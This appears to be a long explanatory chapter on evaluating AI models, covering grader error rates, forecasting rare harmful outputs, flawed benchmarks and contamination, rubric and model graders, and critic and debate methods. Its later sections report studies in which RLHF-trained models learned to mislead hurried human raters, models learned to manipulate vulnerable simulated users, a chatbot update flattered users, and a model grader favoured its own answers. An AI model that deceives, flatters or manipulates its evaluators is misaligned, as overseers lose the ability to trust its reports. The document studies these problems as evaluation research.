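Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or about 7%, are real failures. The grader judges 99% of outputs correctly, but good outputs are so common that the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the failures it catches. A developer who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 1.08%, more than ten times the true rate.

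A developer who knew the grader's error rates exactly could correct for them. Subtracting the 1% of false alarms from the 1.079% of flags and dividing by 0.79 gives the true failure rate of 0.1%. But a small mistake in the assumed error rates can make the result meaningless. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.9% of good outputs and the developer assumed 1%, the corrected failure rate would be negative.

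People can manage to reread 1,079 flagged outputs and discard the false alarms, but they won't find the 20 failures that the grader passed. If every flag in a test of 3,000 outputs turns out to be a false alarm, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or one in 800 instead of one in 1,000. That assumes the grader misses failures at random. If it always misses a certain kind, such as a plausible but invented registration number, no amount of testing with that grader can set an upper limit on how common that mistake is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same concern in medicine, advising reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked when a trial reports no side effects.

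### Forecasting from the worst cases

Ordinary tests record whether each answer was a failure, but not how likely the request was to cause one. A request that the model refuses in a test might still get a harmful answer once in 400 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability, and uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests.

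The researchers estimate the elicitation probability p for every request in the test, take the ten highest and convert each into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

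In an invented example, the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.012%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.25%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 9 and 6, so the tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. Extending this pattern gives 4 and then 2.7, which correspond to probabilities of 1.8% for the worst request in 10,000 and about 7% for the worst in 100,000. The tester could use these estimates to anticipate a risky request before anyone has written it.

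Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%. The average error across all settings, on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

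The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble but not to certify that a model is safe. They assume that future requests will come from the same source as the test requests, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the source changes. In most of the experiments, they measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, instead of judging whole answers. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of requests, but that is about 10,000 times as many as they tested, and the trend might not hold that far.

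### Making rare failures common

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tried to make a rare failure frequent enough to count, then calculate back to its normal rate. They used a small open model that they had trained to write a secure check of a secret code. An insecure check leaks information through the time it takes to run. In 2,000 attempts, the model typically wrote no insecure checks, so direct testing gave only an upper limit on the failure rate.

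Reichherzer and colleagues compared the model's word probabilities before and after the security training. They then reversed the change and continued past the original model until failures were common. From the failures in one batch, they estimated the failure rate at that point and how fast it would fall on the way back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 such tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. With about 1,000 scored answers, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure directly.

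The method requires the word probabilities of both versions of the model. It therefore suits developers and people who study openly released models, but the police force could not use it on a commercial chatbot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without a second model. It spends more of the attempts on half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, but it identifies those answers from signals inside the model, which an outside customer usually can't see either. Both methods also require somebody to specify the failure first.

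Outsiders can still do better than random sampling if they are good at provoking failures. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if dangerous models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000. The campaign would not measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure, and its value depends on both percentages being right. To check the 90%, testers have to run the campaign against a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

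## Reviews and audits of benchmarks

A benchmark result means little if the questions measure the wrong ability or the answer key is wrong, even if the tester runs thousands of questions and calculates careful error bars. Researchers who check published benchmarks often find one of these problems.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used a small language model to narrow those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522 and kept 445, mainly papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

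For each benchmark, the experts recorded what its designers wanted to measure, which task they used, how they scored the answers and what they claimed based on the results. The designers of GSM8K, for example, wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. They used school word problems and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the answer key.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. If two benchmarks define it differently, a model could do well on one and badly on the other even if neither benchmark contains a mistake.

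Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question in plain English. About 41% used made-up tasks at least some of the time, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Exams written for people can also be a poor guide to a model's abilities. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

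Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did, but Bean and colleagues accepted weak evidence, counting papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About 31% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, probably the comparison a police force would most want to see.

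The experts did not always agree with one another. Two of them coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was .524. In the version that Bean and colleagues used,

κ = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where a is the share of papers on which the two experts agree and k is the number of possible answers. For a yes/no question, a kappa of .524 means that they agree on about 76% of papers. For a question with four possible answers, it means 64%. Figures that depend on judgement, such as the share of contested definitions, are therefore rougher than their decimals suggest.

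The sample covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the private tests that developers run before a release, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. It also gives every benchmark the same weight, although developers report a few with nearly every new model and hardly anyone uses some of the others.

### Checking validity with numbers

Psychologists have a standard way to check whether a test measures what its designers say it does. Its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

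This is harder to check with language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose that, across many models, scores on a new arithmetic benchmark have a correlation of 0.95 with scores on an older arithmetic benchmark and 0.80 with scores on a contract-law benchmark. (These figures are invented.) The new benchmark seems to measure legal knowledge nearly as well as arithmetic. But suppose that scores on all three benchmarks also have a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the model. A standard formula removes the part of each correlation r that size accounts for:

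(r − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²).

This leaves a correlation of 0.82 between the two arithmetic benchmarks and 0.28 between arithmetic and law. The new benchmark now looks much more like a test of arithmetic.

Researchers who have scores from many benchmarks often use a latent factor model, which tries to explain all the scores with a few hidden abilities. In a simple version with one ability,

score = loading × ability + error,

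where the loading is how strongly the benchmark depends on the ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis, applied this method to results from a public leaderboard of language models. The main "ability" that emerged seemed to be a stand-in for the size of the model.

Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its abilities, its abilities affect its scores, and each score contains some measurement error. This statistical model fitted the results better than the ordinary factor model, even allowing for its complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, the regular patterns linking an AI model's size to its performance.

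This weakens some earlier evidence for general abilities. The analysis that explained 27 tasks with three factors used an ordinary factor model, so its results may partly reflect model size. Similarly, a buyer may learn little more from a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark than that the model is large. Factor models allow for random errors in scores, but they can't detect an answer key that is wrong in the same way for every model.

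### Wrong answer keys

Several widely used benchmarks had serious errors in their answer keys. A key for a difficult task is harder to check than one for finding registration numbers in statements, which a police force can check by rereading the statements.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a person fixed it, and has to write a fix. Hidden automated tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI built this set in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI discarded the flawed ones.

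By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In about 36%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if it used another name. In another 19%, the tests checked for work beyond what was described, such as fixing three bugs when the description covered only one.

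OpenAI chose problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above about 84%, and the best models were already near that limit. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because a problem that models regularly pass with a bad fix looks solved and never enters the sample.

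OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken. Neither group closely examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

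Some of these flaws make tasks too easy. Lenient tests, which can pass an incomplete fix, were the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. Models had scored 80.3% on the public tasks, so the broken 30% cannot all be impossible. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are lenient, if it guesses an unstated requirement, or if it remembers the answer from its training.

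Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors, even though a problem usually has one right answer. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the second version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

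AI models are now useful for finding errors in benchmarks, but they could bias the review. A model notices a wrong answer key most easily when its own answer is different. If its answer matches the wrong key, the error is more likely to go unnoticed, and the model will keep getting credit for a wrong answer. Human reviewers therefore still need to check some of the problems that no model flags.

### Contamination

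Contamination means a model has seen test questions or their answers during training. The developer of the face matcher avoided it by holding back 1,000 pairs of photographs. A developer that trains on much of the public internet has more trouble avoiding it, because many benchmarks, or the material behind them, are online. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions before an exam, since they might not memorise the answers but will do better than students who never saw the questions.

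OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which wasn't specified in the task description. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this option had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, so the model evidently had some information about the real fix.

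OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem to test what they had memorized. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's ID number and produced exact details of the description and the fix. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest examples manually.

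A model that can recite a fix has almost certainly seen it, but a tester can't tell from this how many points contamination added to the score. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, partly because they knew requirements that the descriptions left out. Contamination can therefore hide a faulty answer key, because a model that remembers the fix can pass a problem that every model might otherwise fail.

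Benchmark designers can reduce the risk by keeping questions private or protecting them with a password. They can also add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI helped to fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so the problems are not equally private for every developer. Reusing old questions also adds risk, because a model may have been trained on them long before the new benchmark came out. Bean and colleagues found that about 43% of benchmarks took at least some material from earlier ones.

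### How the answer format changed a medical result

A benchmark with new questions and a carefully prepared answer key can still give different results depending on how the model has to answer. Researchers disagreed about this in 2026, after a study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with measurements such as blood tests and one without. They sent every version to the tool 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one letter:

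- A: monitor the problem at home;
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks;
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours;
- D: go to the emergency department now.

Three physicians had set the correct levels. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the tool chose level C when the correct level was D. But those 64 responses came from only four cases: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without measurements. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses. Sixteen variations on one case are far from independent tests, so the 51.6% is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

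OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool, according to Pulse, a news site for health professionals. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already listed the single letter as a limitation, but they expected real patients to fare no better because trials with users suggest that people leave out symptoms and misapply advice.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the evaluation format affected the results. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They began with a partial replication, using 17 cases of their own. In the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from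 none to all 25. The two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. An early version of the paper attributed the failures to the format, not the models' abilities.

The researchers then ran a fuller replication on the original study's 60 cases, and the overall result reversed. The table shows results for six models. "Rated too low" means the model recommended less urgent care than the answer key required.

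| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Rated too low, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text answers now looked worse, largely because they had to be converted back into letters. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. Two model graders were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the "if", so they often recorded a C. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose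 D every time. About 60% of all free-text answers depended in this way on information the patient hadn't yet supplied, and a single-message test can't include the patient's reply.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues no longer claim that natural conversation generally restores the models' performance. They concede that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because the models wrote new answers for each format. Their results still make it hard to treat any one of these percentages as a model's error rate. They recommend that testers report results for several formats and let the model ask questions, with the patient's answers scripted in advance.

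The format doesn't fully explain the results. In the asthma case without measurements, most answers in all four formats recommended something less urgent than emergency care. The dispute over this case is partly about the answer key. The three physicians in the original study had chosen emergency care (D), but the physician who checked a sample of the replication's results doubted that it was the only defensible answer. Neither study can establish how safe ChatGPT Health is for patients, since one used written cases and the other didn't test the product.

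### What a sound benchmark can establish

Benchmarks are better at comparing models than at measuring how often a model will be right in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that correcting FrontierMath raised all the scores but left the rankings similar. An error in the answer key lowers the score of every model that finds the right answer, so it can distort the scores badly without changing the rankings much.

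Giving two models the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two models score 950 and 960 out of 1,000, so their error bars overlap. The second model got 12 questions right that the first got wrong, and the first got 2 right that the second got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. A split of 45 to 35 would give the same totals, but one at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time. A tester needs the results for each question to tell these cases apart.

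The comparison is fair only if the benchmark's flaws affect both models about equally. Contamination or the test's format may help one model more than another. In the partial replication's asthma case, a test that accepted only letters would have put the Claude models 100 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a free-text test would have shown a tie. Rankings also vary between fields. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra set a record on the organisation's index for mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its index for software engineering, 164 to 167.

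A sound benchmark can also show that a model is able to do a task at all. If a model solves an unpublished problem that would take a mathematician several days, and the answer key is correct, the model probably didn't guess or memorise the answer. That doesn't show how reliably it will solve similar problems, let alone how well it will summarise a witness statement. A police force could use benchmarks to choose two or three models to try, then compare them on its own witness statements.

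## How developers and experts check outputs that have no answer key

A police force that wants to compare how well models summarise its witness statements needs somebody to decide which summaries are good. Developers have the same problem with legal advice, research reports and most other long outputs. They check outputs that can be run, such as code, by running them, and rely on experts, other models or both to judge the rest.

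### Running the code

Computer code is the easiest case, because automated tests can run it and check whether every result is right. Tests cost almost nothing to rerun on a new model, but they check only what their writer thought of. Some tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were also too strict because, as OpenAI notes, programmers had written them to check one specific change.

*Research Update* (2025), the study by Rein that Relins and Birks cite, shows how much tests can miss. It was published by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model's code passed all the programmers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the outputs in full and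 found that the projects could not accept any of them without changes.

The evidence that code can pass the tests and still be unfit for use comes from only four of the 15 outputs, the ones that passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair code that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. These estimates are rough guesses by people who didn't run the projects, and both projects have stricter standards than a lot of code needs.

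In a much larger follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The automated tests had passed 265 of these changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

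METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests, and the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the problem.

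The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. It assumed that code which failed the tests was unacceptable, after finding an exception in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of the tasks that models most often failed found far more tests that reject good code than METR did, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

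### Scoring with a rubric

An expert can write down beforehand what a good witness summary should contain, even though nobody can test the summary by running it, as they could with code. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 realistic questions, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 yes/no criteria. The expert gives each criterion a weight between −10 and +10. A weight of 8 or more means an answer fails without that element, and a weight of 1 to 3 marks a welcome extra. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

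The score for one answer is

(sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose a witness who wasn't wearing her glasses says she saw a man leave by the back door "around ten, maybe later". A chatbot summarizes her account as "The witness saw a man leave by the back door around ten", and two officers grade the summary using a rubric written for prosecutors.

| Criterion | Weight | Officer A | Officer B |
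|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that she saw a man leave | +9 | Met | Met |
| Says that she didn't have her glasses on | +9 | Not met | Not met |
| Conveys that she was unsure of the time | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Says that he left by the back door | +3 | Met | Met |
| Adds something that she didn't say | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | 27 possible | 12/27 = 44% | 18/27 = 67% |

Officer B thinks "around" conveys enough doubt, but Officer A does not. They agree on four of the five criteria, yet their scores are 22 points apart.

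Most studies of graders report Cohen's kappa. Like the measure of agreement in the review of 445 benchmarks, it corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates that agreement from how often each grader says "met". Officer A says "met" for 40% of criteria and Officer B for 60%, so they would agree by chance on 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of criteria. They agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or 0.62. Akyürek and colleagues measured a similar kappa, 0.589, when two experts graded answers to 101 of the *PRBench* tasks.

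How closely graders agree depends on how the criteria are worded and on the subject. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, found that agreement between people and model graders was about 20 percentage points higher with yes/no criteria than with three levels, because graders interpret partial credit differently. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts had a kappa (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.80 on how well replies soothed the person, but only 0.40 on another quality. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in tax law agreed even less, scoring 0.367 on 20 statements, also on a scale where 1 is perfect.

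Applying a rubric can be cheap. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts scored 50 items for about $221 in total. Writing a good rubric takes much more work. For *PRBench*, one expert wrote each rubric, a second revised it, and others checked samples.

A rubric also can't penalise a mistake that its writer didn't foresee, unless it has a broad criterion such as the last one in the table. And because the score is a sum, minor points can make up for a serious omission. A summary that mentions the glasses but leaves out the door and the doubt about the time would score 18/27, the same as Officer B gave the original, though a prosecutor would much prefer the summary with the glasses. The force could avoid this by failing any summary that leaves out the glasses.

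### Comparing with a professional's work

An expert who can't list everything that makes a report good may still be able to say which of two reports is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a large OpenAI evaluation, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, along with the work they had produced. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average. Other people in the same occupation then compared the professional's work with a model's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

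Each comparison took over an hour. With 220 tasks, three outputs per task and three graders per output, evaluating one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of one person's working time. Few police forces could spare that much staff time even once, let alone after every update.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtracted the difference between two graders' scores from 1. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Two graders picking winners by coin toss would average 50%, so professionals with an hour to spend still disagreed a good deal about which work was better.

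The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had recognisable styles. The grades also reflected appearance, with Claude doing especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. More importantly, a win rate doesn't measure how often outputs are valid. A model can lose with a usable report because the professional's was excellent, or win with a flawed one because the professional made a worse mistake.

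In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare four AI tools' answers to 620 real questions from other physicians. Half of the ratings took about two minutes or less. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, to three general models on every quality they judged. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on a five-point scale 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% for random ratings. Their kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, were between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify.

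OpenEvidence sent out the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues have no ties to the company and planned their analysis before seeing the data. They found that physicians who didn't use OpenEvidence still preferred it, but by a smaller margin. An earlier study, in which 12 physicians scored each answer separately against a rubric, had rated general models higher. The two studies used different questions, graders and methods, so it isn't clear which of these explains the opposite results.

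### Letting a model grade

A model grader costs much less than a professional. *ProfBench* (2025), which uses 15 to 60 criteria per question, reports a cost of about $3.50 to have a model grader decide which criteria a model's answers meet. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.5 from the model grader and 52.7 from human graders, while Grok 4 averaged 50.5 and 51.8. The two kinds of grader agree closely enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to measure how much better o3 is than Grok 4, because the model grader found a gap of 3 points and the human graders found a gap of 0.9.

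When they grade with an expert's rubric, models often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. On *PRBench*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly lower at 0.535. Much of this agreement comes from the rubric, because checking whether an answer mentions a deadline takes less legal knowledge than knowing that the deadline matters.

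Models did worse when Feng and colleagues had them repeat the physicians' comparisons without a rubric. They usually chose the same winner as the physicians but ranked the other tools differently. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the models' verdicts didn't help, as the combined ranking scored −0.067.

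These figures look worse than they are, partly because there were only four tools to rank. A grader that picked the right winner and reversed the other three would score 0. The physicians also rated Gemini and Claude as almost equally accurate, so reversing those two is hardly a mistake. GPT-5.5's bias toward its own outputs is a more serious problem. The grader OpenAI built for *GDPval* had a similar weakness. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time overall, but less often on the work of capable OpenAI models. A developer that grades its new model with its old one should therefore also have people or a competitor's model grade a sample.

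Consistency is a poor substitute for checking a grader against people. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but a grader that makes the same mistake every time would also be consistent. Small checks against people leave a lot of room for error too. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced *GDPval*'s experts with a model that had agreed with people in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. When failures are rare, even a grader that is nearly always right can raise many more false alarms than it finds real failures.

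### When approval becomes the target

Developers use ratings to train models as well as to test them. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the company's main human evaluation at the time, in which paid workers chatted with two models and picked the more helpful or harmless response. The results depended on the workers' motivation and their ability to spot flaws. If a developer trains a model to win such comparisons, the model can win more often by giving correct answers or by making errors that the workers don't notice.

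Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a program predicts they would approve of. The researchers used it to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these judgments with the known answers.

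After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were not correct more often. A developer who looked only at the approval ratings would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests a hurried person would try.

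The raters were short of time and the models are now old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current products. But the problem has turned up elsewhere. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when at most 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that training on their thumbs-up ratings was partly to blame.

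Experts also have weaknesses that training could exploit. Feng and colleagues found that physicians tended to rate the longer of two answers as more accurate, whichever tool wrote it. The longer answers may have been better, but a model rewarded for such ratings could learn to pad its answers. Akyürek and colleagues mention that researchers are now trying rubrics as a training reward. Rubrics may reduce the influence of length and charm on ratings, though a model could still learn to make errors that the rubric leaves out. A sensible precaution is to keep some graders and criteria out of training, as the developer of the face matcher did with some of its photographs.

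### Outputs beyond the grader's ability

Wen and colleagues could measure the damage because they had an answer key that their raters couldn't see. Without one, testers have to rely on graders who may know less than the model, and grading seems to get harder as outputs improve. In *GDPval*, both people and the model grader agreed most on the work of weaker models. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model graders applied the same rubrics to reports from three AI research tools. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.654 on the weakest tool's reports and 0.398 on the strongest's, falling to 0.314 on the most important criteria. Some of this drop in agreement is natural, because glaring omissions are easy to spot and graders may reasonably differ over subtle ones.

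*BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, found that a model grader could replace the expert, under the study's statistical test, on answers written by people but not on answers written by AI. The correlation between the grader's and the humans' scores for whether the result was correct also fell, from 0.76 to 0.62. A developer who checks a grader on human work may therefore trust it too much when it grades AI answers.

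High agreement between graders doesn't show that their judgments are correct. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts for each pair. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, and a model grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. If each expert were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two experts would agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, which matches the observed rate. Under the same assumptions, the grader would have to be right 95% of the time to agree with individual experts 68% of the time.

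That would be impressive, but the sample is tiny. The 95% range for the grader's agreement starts at 54%, which by the same calculation would mean the grader is right only 60% of the time. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a fluent but mistaken report could mislead both the experts and the grader. *What Users Cannot See* adds that a model can agree better with the average of several experts than they do with one another because averaging removes their individual differences, so it doesn't follow that the model is the better judge.

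### Critics and opposing arguments

A developer can use a model to help the expert instead of replacing them. This critic model reads an output and lists possible faults, and the expert checks the list before giving a score. This is useful when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. An officer might read four pages and miss the glasses, but if the critic model flags the witness's mention of them on page three, the officer can check it in seconds.

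*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes such a critic, which OpenAI trained to review computer code. Some of the training code contained bugs that people had planted, so the researchers knew what the critic should find. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of paid programmers 63% of the time. The critic caught more bugs than the programmers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, because they understood the code well enough to discard false alarms.

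In another method, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models argued about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Hearing from both sides seems to help judges more than hearing from one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), which used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

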